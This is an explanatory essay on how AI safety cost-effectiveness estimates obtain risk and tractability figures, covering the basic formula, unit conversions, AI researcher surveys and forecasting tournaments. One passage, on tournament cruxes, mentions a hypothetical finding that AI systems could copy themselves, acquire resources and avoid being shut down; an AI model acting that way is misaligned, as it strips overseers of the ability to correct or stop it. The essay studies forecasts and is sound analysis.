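# Where alignment-difficulty numbers in AI safety cost-effectiveness estimates come from

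## What the numbers measure and how an estimate uses them

A cost-effectiveness estimate divides the cost of a piece of work by the good it does. In global health, the unit of good is often a life saved. GiveWell, which recommends health charities backed by strong trial evidence, estimated in 2024 that saving a life cost roughly $3,000 to $5,500. AI safety work tries to stop advanced AI systems from causing disasters, and estimates usually measure its benefit by how much it lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Is there an AI safety GiveWell?*, written by a donor looking for such estimates, gives an example of a useful answer: $10 million to a certain organisation would produce a 0.01 to 0.1% reduction in extinction risk from AI by 2035.

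Nobody can check an answer like that against experience. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) points out that a randomised trial would need many copies of the world, some with the project and some without. One way round this is to forecast a nearer event whose outcome can be checked. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) does so for 18 AI safety proposals. For one group, Transluce, the event is a leading AI company or a government institute documenting its use of Transluce's tools in an official model evaluation. Someone still has to judge how much safer the world is when such an event happens.

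Funders have the most money at stake in these judgements. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) it expected to pass $1 billion for 2026. According to a reply to the donor's question, large funders have little reason to publish their analyses, because their money comes in either way and publication only exposes them to criticism. Most of the public estimates therefore come from elsewhere. The charity evaluator SoGive commissioned NunoSempere's piece some years before it appeared. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released a software tool in 2023 that compares health, animal welfare and existential risk projects. Economists and philosophers have estimated how much governments should spend. A first-year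 university student choosing a career built the calculator in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (2026).

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

All of these estimates need a figure for how hard it is to make AI safe. This alignment-difficulty number can be any of three things.

The risk level is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by a stated date, given a stated amount of safety work. Changing either condition changes what the number means. For example, a 5% risk by 2100 if the safety field keeps growing implies that AI is much more dangerous than a 5% risk by 2100 if all safety work stops.

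Responsiveness is how much the risk level falls for a given increase in safety work or spending. Many writers call it tractability.

Success probability is the chance that AI is made safe in time, given a stated amount of safety work. It differs from the risk level because a catastrophe also requires somebody to build the dangerous system. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* uses figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of human-level AI by 2120 at 50% and the chance of existential catastrophe, if such AI is built, at 20%. Multiplying these gives a risk level of 10%. If every failure to make such AI safe ended in catastrophe, the success probability would be 80%. Suppose an extra $1 billion of research raised it to 80.2%. The risk level would fall from 10% to 9.9%, and that fall is the responsiveness. Calculating responsiveness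 therefore requires success probabilities for two different amounts of work.

A high level of risk isn't evidence that the risk responds well to spending. Suppose AI carries a 50% risk, but today's research is almost useless against the systems that will matter, so $1 billion removes only a hundred-thousandth of that risk. Zhang (2021), in *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%...*, takes an asteroid risk of one in a million this century and supposes that a project costing $100,000 could remove a tenth of it. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good per dollar and produced much of this literature.) The asteroid project would reduce risk 200 times as much per dollar, even though the asteroid risk is 500,000 times smaller.

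The economist Charles Jones built the distinction into a model of what society should spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, writes the risk after spending x as

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α sets how quickly money removes that share. (The paper multiplies x by the population, which Jones sets to one.) Few people have intuitions about α, so Jones asks what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if a country spent its entire GDP for one year on the problem. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With standard American figures for the value of a life, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. If the removable share is a fifth of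 its baseline, the best policy is to spend nothing, even though the risk without spending is still 1%. Spending nothing is also best if a year's GDP would remove only a fifth as much of the removable risk, or if the risk without spending is a tenth of its baseline.

### The basic formula

Most estimates, however elaborate, contain this division:

cost per unit of absolute risk reduction = spending ÷ (risk level × relative reduction bought)

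The relative reduction is the share of the existing risk that the money removes. For example, if AI carried a 10% risk and $1 billion of extra safety work removed 1% of that risk, the risk would fall by 0.1 percentage points, from 10% to 9.9%. People in the field often measure such small changes in basis points. A basis point is 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000, so the $1 billion would buy a reduction of ten basis points at $100 million each. Zhang's asteroid project also comes to $100 million per basis point, though its risk and budget are both tiny.

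The table starts from the invented case and changes its inputs by a factor of ten.

| Spending | Risk level | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | 1% | 0.1 points | $100 million |
| $10 billion | 10% | 1% | 0.1 points | $1 billion |
| $1 billion | 1% | 1% | 0.01 points | $1 billion |
| $1 billion | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01 points | $1 billion |
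| $1 billion | 10% | 10% | 1 point | $10 million |
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001 points | $10 billion |

If the risk level is ten times too high, the work looks ten times more cost-effective than it is. The same is true of the relative reduction, and if both are ten times too high, the estimate is off by a factor of a hundred. The student's calculator, for example, used a 0.75% risk of AI catastrophe and credited it to Samotsvety, a forecasting group. In May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that its estimate had been 25%. The calculator's results are roughly proportional to the risk level, so the error changed them by a factor of about 33.

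Tenfold errors also change decisions, because they can move a grant across a funding bar, the most that a funder will pay for a stated reduction in risk. In 2021 Zhang was comfortable funding work at about $100 million per basis point, leaned weakly against it at $1 billion, and opposed it at costs far above $10 billion. Zhang would make the grant in the first row of the table and would probably decline the three below it.

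A funding bar has the same unit as a cost estimate, so readers can easily confuse the two. NunoSempere derived a low bar of about $5.4 million per basis point by supposing that everyone who funds work on existential risk spent all their money, some $3 billion to $15 billion, and eliminated the whole risk, some 7% to 30%. The calculation includes a risk level but no evidence about how much the risk responds to spending, since it assumes a relative reduction of 100%. Funders should be eager to buy risk reduction at that price, but the calculation doesn't show whether any project can achieve it for that amount.

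Economists often express responsiveness as an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. In Jones's model, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption equals this elasticity times the risk level times the value of a remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones's rough lower bounds for these factors are 0.01, 1% and 180, which multiply to 1.8%. The first two factors correspond to the two in the basic formula, and a tenfold error in either again changes this rough answer tenfold.

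Some estimates state the absolute reduction in risk directly instead of calculating it by multiplication. Shulman and Thornley judge that a package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost under $400 billion over a decade and cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. They add that a full defence of this claim would need more room than their chapter has. The figures imply a cost of at most $40 billion per basis point, which is cheap enough to pass the cost-benefit tests that American agencies apply to safety rules. Because they don't calculate the reduction from a risk level, a mistake about that level doesn't automatically change the result, but the result depends entirely on their judgement of what the money achieves. The total also can't be used as a price for AI safety, because AI work accounts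 for at most $10 billion of it.

The formula also treats the risk level and the relative reduction as independent, though they may be related. Somebody who puts the risk at 50% often does so because they think the problem is very hard, and if it is, another $1 billion would remove a smaller share of the risk. An estimate that takes its risk level from a pessimist and its relative reduction from an optimist uses a combination that neither would accept. Rethink Priorities lists as a limitation of its own tool that it draws each input independently of the others. The tool does allow for the possibility that a project backfires and raises the risk, in which case the relative reduction is negative and a cost per basis point has no meaning.

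### Absolute and relative reductions, and the smaller units

"Reduces the risk by 10%" can describe an absolute or a relative reduction. An absolute reduction is measured in percentage points. In *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a 10% absolute reduction takes a 20% risk to 10%, or a 70% risk to 60%. A relative reduction is a share of the existing risk, so a 10% relative reduction would take the same two risks to 18% and 63%. In the donor's example, if "0.01 to 0.1%" is absolute, $10 million buys one to ten basis points, at $1 million to $10 million each. If it is relative and the existing risk is 10%, each basis point costs ten times as much.

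Even practised estimators make mistakes when converting between units. NunoSempere reports that, under the default settings of Rethink Priorities' tool, spending $8 billion to $20 billion reduces existential risk by 0.6%, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the cost is $133 million to $333 million per basis point. If the 0.6% is a relative reduction, the cost per basis point is even higher.

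Overlooking the time period causes a similar mistake. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, assumes that $1 billion a year removes 1% of the risk. This resembles the invented case above, but Lewis starts from a 1% risk over the century and has the spending continue every year until the century ends. Reducing the risk by one basis point therefore costs about $100 billion, a thousand times the price in the invented case. Lewis's starting risk is a tenth as large, which accounts for a factor of ten, and the hundred years of payments account for the remaining factor of a hundred.

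Even a basis point is too large a unit for single careers or modest donations. A microprobability is one chance in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point. *Introducing Impact List* (2026), which presents a website ranking wealthy donors by the good their gifts do, uses cost per microprobability as its input for projects that change the odds of a catastrophe. Some writers call the unit a microdoom when the catastrophe is existential. With eight billion people alive, averting one microdoom saves 8,000 present lives in expectation. The invented case works out at $1 million per microdoom, or $125 per life, and a commenter on Lewis's essay reached the same figure per life from the same inputs.

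The unit lets people compare projects without first agreeing on how many people might live in the future, but other disagreements remain. According to one reply to the microdooms post, two people who agree on how much a project lowers the risk over the next few decades can still differ a hundredfold in their estimates of the microdooms it averts, if one of them expects the dangerous period to last a hundred times longer.

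### Where modellers get the inputs

A single estimate often mixes sources of different kinds. The student's calculator offers risk levels from a survey and a forecasting tournament, while its responsiveness, a 5% relative reduction for each doubling of research effort, goes back to a suggestion by a forum commenter. Modellers draw on five kinds of source:

- Surveys of AI researchers gather stated probabilities from large numbers of people, and can supply a risk level, or either of the other two quantities if the questionnaire covers it.
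- Forecasting tournaments, in which selected forecasters give probabilities, argue and revise, can supply a risk level or a success probability, and could supply responsiveness if the organisers posed the same question under two amounts of safety work.
- Individual experts can supply all three, because one person can state a risk level, break it into steps and guess how far more work would shift it.
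- Assumptions about the shape of the problem, such as the rule in the microdooms post that returns grow with the logarithm of the workforce, can supply responsiveness or a path for success probability, once somebody has guessed the total for the rule to spread out.
- Values copied from earlier models can supply whichever quantity the earlier model contained, as when Lewis borrows the 1% relative reduction from a paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie.

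## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run four surveys that ask published AI researchers how soon AI will reach various milestones and how likely it is to end in disaster. Katja Grace led all four, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results had not been published when Grace wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys' methods in October 2025. The 2023 answers, collected less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT, are now dated.

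For each survey, the team emailed people who had recently published at leading AI venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey, which went to authors at two machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. The 2022 survey drew on the same two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which expanded to six venues and offered respondents $50 each.

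| Edition | Replies | Response rate | Median for "extremely bad" | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 9% |

The last two columns come from a question in all three editions. Respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Answers for this worst outcome varied widely around the 5% median. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), a quarter of respondents put it at 0%, while 48% put it at 10% or more.

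In 2022 the team added a more direct question about the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some randomly chosen respondents saw a version that attributed the catastrophe to human inability to control advanced AI. The 2023 survey added a third version, limited to the next 100 years. That year the general version had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, the control version 10% and 19.4%, and the 100-year version 5% and 14.4%. The control version had a higher median than the general version in both years, though it should have been lower because losing control of AI is only one way for AI to cause extinction. AI Impacts suggests this could be noise, since different people answered each version, or the common tendency to find a more detailed story more likely.

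### How hard and how valuable alignment work is

The surveys also asked about alignment directly. Respondents read a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a machine pursuing a goal that omits something people care about may sacrifice that thing completely. They then said how hard this problem is, and how valuable it is to work on today, compared with other problems in AI.

In 2016, 33% of surveyed AI researchers called the alignment problem harder or much harder than other AI problems. In both 2022 and 2023, 57% did. The share who thought it less valuable or much less valuable to work on than other AI problems fell from 63% in 2016 to 40% in 2022, while the share who thought it more valuable rose from about 8% to 27%. In 2023, respondents still didn't generally rate it as more valuable than other problems.

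Neither answer can go into a cost-effectiveness estimate. "Harder than other problems in AI" isn't a success probability, because nobody has said how likely researchers are to solve the other problems. The answers about value are closer to responsiveness, but they are also comparisons with other AI research and don't include an amount of money or a reduction in risk.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked respondents how much less AI progress they would expect if only half as much researcher effort had gone into AI over the previous decade. The median answer was 30% less. A matching question about the effect of safety research on the level of risk would have given modellers the number they lack.

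### Asking other people

Risk estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers from the same two conferences, run by a partly different team. The median answer was 2% on a question similar but not identical to the "extremely bad" one.

People who work on AI safety give much higher numbers. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. *Existential risk from AI survey results* gives a median of 20% for the chance that the future turns out drastically worse than it could have because humanity did too little technical safety research. The median was 30% for the chance of the same loss because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. These figures aren't directly comparable with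 AI Impacts' 5%, because the future could be drastically worse than it might have been without human extinction. The question about too little research is unusual because it bears on responsiveness, meaning how much of the danger enough research would have prevented. It doesn't cover how much research would be enough or what that would cost.

Specialists know the arguments better than most machine-learning researchers do, but many of them chose the field because they were already worried. One commenter also thought that knowing the survey came from Bensinger might have influenced some answers. Prior worry also makes it hard to interpret *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey which found that many AI experts had little exposure to core safety concepts, and that the least familiar were the least concerned. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether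 learning about the risk makes people worry or worry leads them to learn about it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a version of AI Impacts' general extinction question before the event began. The mean answer was 50.5%, and the median was in the 40% to 60% band. The paper attributes much of the gap between these answers and AI Impacts' results to self-selection. The question also differed slightly from AI Impacts' version, offered bands instead of a blank space, and was asked more than two years later, after a period of fast progress in AI.

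Researchers may have become more worried since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster. The surveys asked different questions, and a preference about speed can't be converted into a risk level, but it would be unwise to assume the 5% median still holds.

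### One survey number in a model

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) show how a survey number can be handled in a cost-effectiveness estimate. They argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. To support this, they compare several ways of protecting the future, including work on the safety of artificial superintelligence, with insecticide-treated bednets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100.

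They admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, but say that expert judgement tends to put the risk of existential catastrophe from superintelligence at 1 to 10%. A footnote cites two medians of 5%, one from AI Impacts' 2016 survey and one from a 2008 survey of people at a conference on global catastrophic risks. Their calculation uses a different risk level.

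| Factor | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement of the risk | 1 to 10% | Surveys; not used in the multiplication |
| Risk level over the coming century | at least 0.1% | Chosen as "highly conservative", in light of the surveys and other arguments |
| Relative reduction from $1 billion | at least 1% | Stipulated, with no source |
| Absolute reduction from $1 billion | at least 0.001 percentage points | The two rows above, multiplied |
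| Expected number of future beings | 10²⁴, 10¹⁸ or 10¹⁴ | Main, low and restricted estimates, built from scenarios |
| Lives saved per $100 | 1 trillion, 1 million or 100 | The two rows above, multiplied and divided by 10 million |

The survey therefore supports the risk level that Greaves and MacAskill use, but is not its source. Their figure is fifty times lower than the median they cite, so their argument can tolerate a good deal of error in the survey. Their estimate that $1 billion of spending would remove 1% of the AI risk has no such margin. The estimate is their own, and they say that the money must be "carefully targeted". Earlier in the paper, they take from Millett and Snyder-Beattie the assumption that removing 1% of the risk of an extinction-level pandemic would require $250 billion of spending on health systems, 250 times as much.

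In the units of the basic formula, the result is $10 billion per basis point. Using the survey's 5% instead of 0.1% would reduce that to $200 million.

A fiftyfold difference hardly matters for Greaves and MacAskill's purpose. Even on the restricted estimate of the future, $100 of AI safety work saves 100 lives, 4,000 times as many as $100 spent on bednets. The relative reduction could fall to 0.00025% per $1 billion before bednets saved as many lives per dollar. The difference does matter to a funder choosing between AI safety grants, because a factor of fifty could easily decide whether a grant meets a funding bar like Zhang's.

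### Putting 5% straight into the formula

Other modellers might skip the conservative adjustment and use the survey's median as their risk level. That step depends on four premises:

1. AI researchers know something relevant about the risk.
2. Those who reply have much the same views as those who don't.
3. The question asks for the quantity that the model needs.
4. The median is the right summary of the answers.

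AI researchers understand the technology and have watched it develop, but as Grace and colleagues say in their 2024 paper, they are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Changing the format of a question can shift their answers considerably. Their forecasts can also change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, while their median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. Researchers may have a settled view of the danger that doesn't depend on timing, or 5% may simply be what people write when they think something is unlikely but not negligible. Grace raised a similar worry about the first survey, writing that its result might turn out to be "misuse of small probabilities or something". She later replied in the FAQ that somebody who really meant one in a million would round to 0%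 or 1%, and would have no reason to write 5%. That is a good reason to doubt that 5% stands for something microscopic, but it is weaker evidence that 5% is better than 2% or 10%, which differ by a factor of five in a cost-effectiveness estimate.

Defenders also point out that averaging many rough guesses can cancel out individual errors. This works best when the errors are independent, but some respondents will have read the same published estimates.

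On the direct extinction questions in 2023, researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought about them little. The paper's other evidence on how answers vary with prior thought is contradictory. In one table, 71% of those who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%. In another, their median for the same outcome is 5%, which is impossible if 71% of them were above 10%, so the 71% figure is best left out of any model.

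The response rate was only 15%, so worried researchers may have been more likely to take part. AI Impacts argues against this in detail. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could have come from the AI safety community. Respondents who had barely thought about those effects, and so had little reason to take part out of concern, gave the same 5% median as everybody else. Some known biases would tend to lower the overall median. For example, people who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia were less likely to reply and had a higher median of 10%.

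The 2016 survey, which Greaves and MacAskill cite, is more exposed to non-response bias. According to AI Impacts' *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, only three quarters of those who agreed to take it reached the question about outcomes. Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents and called the differences small, but the non-respondents had on average about 4,500 citations and 11.1 years in the field, compared with 2,700 citations and 8.6 years for respondents. Neither measure predicted when a respondent expected high-level machine intelligence, but either might still predict views on catastrophe.

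Non-response could have affected the median. In 2023, about 42% of respondents put the probability of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. If 51% of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would fall below 5%, and a gap of nine percentage points between the two groups is plausible. A median of zero would require a much larger gap. In 2022, a quarter of respondents answered 0%, and about 55% of non-respondents would have had to give the same answer. The surveys are therefore good evidence that the typical researcher saw some real risk in those years, but weaker evidence that the typical figure was 5% rather than, say, 3%.

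A cost-effectiveness model needs the risk by a stated date, given a stated amount of safety work. The "extremely bad" question has no date, and respondents have to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Greaves and MacAskill need a probability for the coming century, so before using the 2016 figure they would have to adjust it for the chance that such machines never arrive or arrive after that. The aggregate forecast in 2016 was a 50% chance that they would arrive within 45 years. If catastrophe followed soon after their arrival, a 5% conditional risk would mean a risk of about 2.5% over those 45 years. The 2023 version of the question covers 100 years, which removes most of this difficulty and makes it a better choice for modellers who want a survey number.

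No version of the question sets the amount of safety work, so respondents may have had different amounts in mind. The general version also covers every route from AI to catastrophe, including deliberate misuse, which alignment research may do little to prevent. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part, objected that the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen or what the AI involved could do. AI Impacts concedes that it's unclear which outcomes respondents have in mind, and that many may not be thinking of literal extinction.

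The group's main reply is that the survey serves a different purpose. People used to say that nobody working in AI worried about existential risk, and the answers show that this was false. It regards the numbers as rough estimates, and says that more dedicated analysis would often be a better response to them than acting on the exact figures. This is a sound defence of running the survey, but it gives little support for putting the exact figure into a formula.

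A few very high answers pull the mean well above the median. The table below takes five survey results and applies Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion of spending would reduce the risk by 1%.

| Survey question | Median | Mean | Cost per basis point, median | Cost per basis point, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, extremely bad outcome | 5% | 14% | $200 million | $71 million |
| 2023, extremely bad outcome | 5% | 9% | $200 million | $111 million |
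| 2023, extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | $200 million | $62 million |
| 2023, the same, from inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% | $100 million | $52 million |
| 2023, the same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | $200 million | $69 million |

Using the mean instead of the median makes the same work look roughly two to three times as cost-effective. With the means, four of the five results are below the $100 million per basis point that Zhang was comfortable paying, while none are with the medians.

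The case for using the mean is based on expected value. If three equally credible researchers put the risk at 1%, 5% and 39%, and a modeller has no idea which is right, the modeller's own probability should be the average, 15%. Using the median, 5%, would ignore how much higher the risk is if the third researcher is right. Medians also may not add up to 100% when the answers are split between several outcomes. In 2022 the medians for the five outcomes added up to 60%, while the means added up to 99%, short of 100% because of rounding.

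Bad answers affect the median less than the mean. If some respondents who answered 90% had misread the question or wanted to make a point, their answers would raise the mean considerably but barely change the median. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023 while the median did not change, so a modeller who used the mean would have had to cut the estimated benefit by a third within about a year.

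Greaves and MacAskill faced a similar choice over pandemics, where published risk estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. They used the geometric mean (for two numbers, the square root of their product) because an ordinary average "effectively defers to the highest estimate". This won't work on the AI surveys without some adjustment, because a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, and a quarter of respondents gave that answer in 2022.

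## Forecasting tournaments

AI Impacts' surveys record the estimates that busy researchers give on the day. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, tried to get more considered estimates by paying people to argue about them for four months. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT launched. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part, though some secondary accounts swap the two figures. The experts worked on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. The superforecasters had proved unusually accurate in earlier research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, on questions such as who would win a foreign election.

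### How the tournament worked

Every participant gave probabilities that AI, nuclear war and other dangers would cause human extinction, or a lesser catastrophe, by various dates up to 2100. They also answered some of 45 shorter-run questions, for example on the cost of the largest AI training run. The economist Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, described its four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and revised their numbers. Next the organisers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their numbers in writing throughout, and those whose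 comments were voted most useful by their teammates won cash prizes.

The organisers set money aside to reward accuracy on questions with answers due by 2024 or 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people earn the most, on average, by reporting what they believe. Such rewards don't work for questions about 2100, because few people care about a small payment that far away.

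The organisers instead used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts in each field would say, earning money for predicting well. The idea is that if a skilled group's answers tend to be near the truth, the best way to predict them is to think hard about the truth. Karger and colleagues had tested this on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon have answers. They paid a third of them for accuracy and a third for predicting superforecasters' answers, and gave the rest no such incentive. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third.

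Reciprocal scoring depends on the group being predicted having informed views. Karger points out that somebody paid to guess what a random New Yorker thinks about a hard question might say 50%. On extinction risk, the method rewards people for predicting the superforecasters' consensus even if that consensus is badly wrong. It also did not apply directly to the numbers that modellers borrow. Karger says that participants earned nothing for their own long-run probabilities, and the institute's report mainly uses those answers. Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the institute, nevertheless calls the forecasts incentivised.

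### What the two groups answered

The medians below come from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. Extinction includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe means that more than 10% of people die within five years.

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
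| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |

The groups' forecasts differ by a larger factor for nearer dates. Modellers nearly always quote the figures for 2100, but a modeller who wanted the risk by 2035, as in the donor's example, would find a gap much wider than eightfold.

Extinction is also a narrower event than existential catastrophe. A world in which a few billion people survive but permanently lose control of their future wouldn't count as extinction, though it would count in AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment. A modeller who uses 3% or 0.38% as the risk of existential catastrophe therefore leaves out scenarios like this.

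Four months of argument did little to bring the groups together. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% in the first stage to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The absolute gap roughly halved, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. The ratio is what matters to a modeller, because the cost-effectiveness formula multiplies by the risk level.

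Karger doubts that persuasion explains even this much movement, because news during the tournament may have reassured the experts. Dropouts could also have lowered the experts' median without anyone changing their mind, if the more worried experts left first. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cites dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Karger thinks that the people who left would mostly not have changed their forecasts, and that the final medians are still representative of those who started.

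Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and by then having forgotten the details of the forecast. Another said they had never seen written comments change anyone's mind on a subject this complicated. The quality of argument also varied. Karger describes an expert who defended a forecast by citing Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and a superforecaster who replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. Citations like this show that the tournament's estimates aren't wholly independent of older ones.

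In the journal version of the results, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a less flattering explanation for the participants' failure to converge. They argue that the failure would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, on questions too far in the future for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everybody else was.

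### A second attempt, on AI alone

Participants in the tournament had to think about many dangers at once, so the institute tried again with a smaller group and a single topic. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by people in the effective altruism community and by staff at Coefficient Giving, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

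The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. By then each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining gap of about 20 percentage points.

The participants also searched for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds about the risk by 2100. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was and how much it would change their risk estimate. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to Karger, such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But the sceptics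 gave this finding only about a 1% chance, so in expectation it would add less than 0.01 percentage points to their estimate.

One of the top cruxes was expected to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair of participants. The gap could still narrow by more than that by 2030, because the calculation treats each question separately, and several surprises in the same direction could have a larger effect. People may also be bad at predicting how they'll react to news. As Rosenberg and colleagues say, there probably can't be a single question that both sides expect to settle the matter, because they would already disagree less if there were.

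The groups agreed about more than is apparent from their headline figures. Both put the chance of AI outperforming people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. These outcomes are broader than existential catastrophe, but much of the disagreement was still about timing. The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

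A cost-effectiveness model that uses the sceptics' forecasts and stops at 2100 therefore includes hardly any risk for safety research to reduce. Extending the model by several centuries would bring the two risk levels closer together, but the modeller would have to decide whether safety research done in the 2020s still helps against systems built in the 2400s.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

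By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% probability and the experts 8.6%. Language models also did better than expected on three benchmarks, which test mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts. Across these four questions, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

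The other results don't support giving the experts' 3% more trust. On climate technology, the experts missed by more. They expected machines to be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts had expected faster technical change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were closer only on AI. Over all 38 questions, the difference in accuracy between the two groups was small and not statistically significant. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters typically did worse than both a simple rule that assumed nothing would change and one that extended existing trends.

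The institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their concern about long-run risk from AI. This is partly because worried and unworried participants had given similar short-run forecasts, so the results couldn't separate the two groups. Karger compares the problem to standing at the start of a curve, where it's hard to tell whether it will stay flat or grow exponentially. The answers due in 2030 may help more. For example, the experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, while the superforecasters gave 1%.

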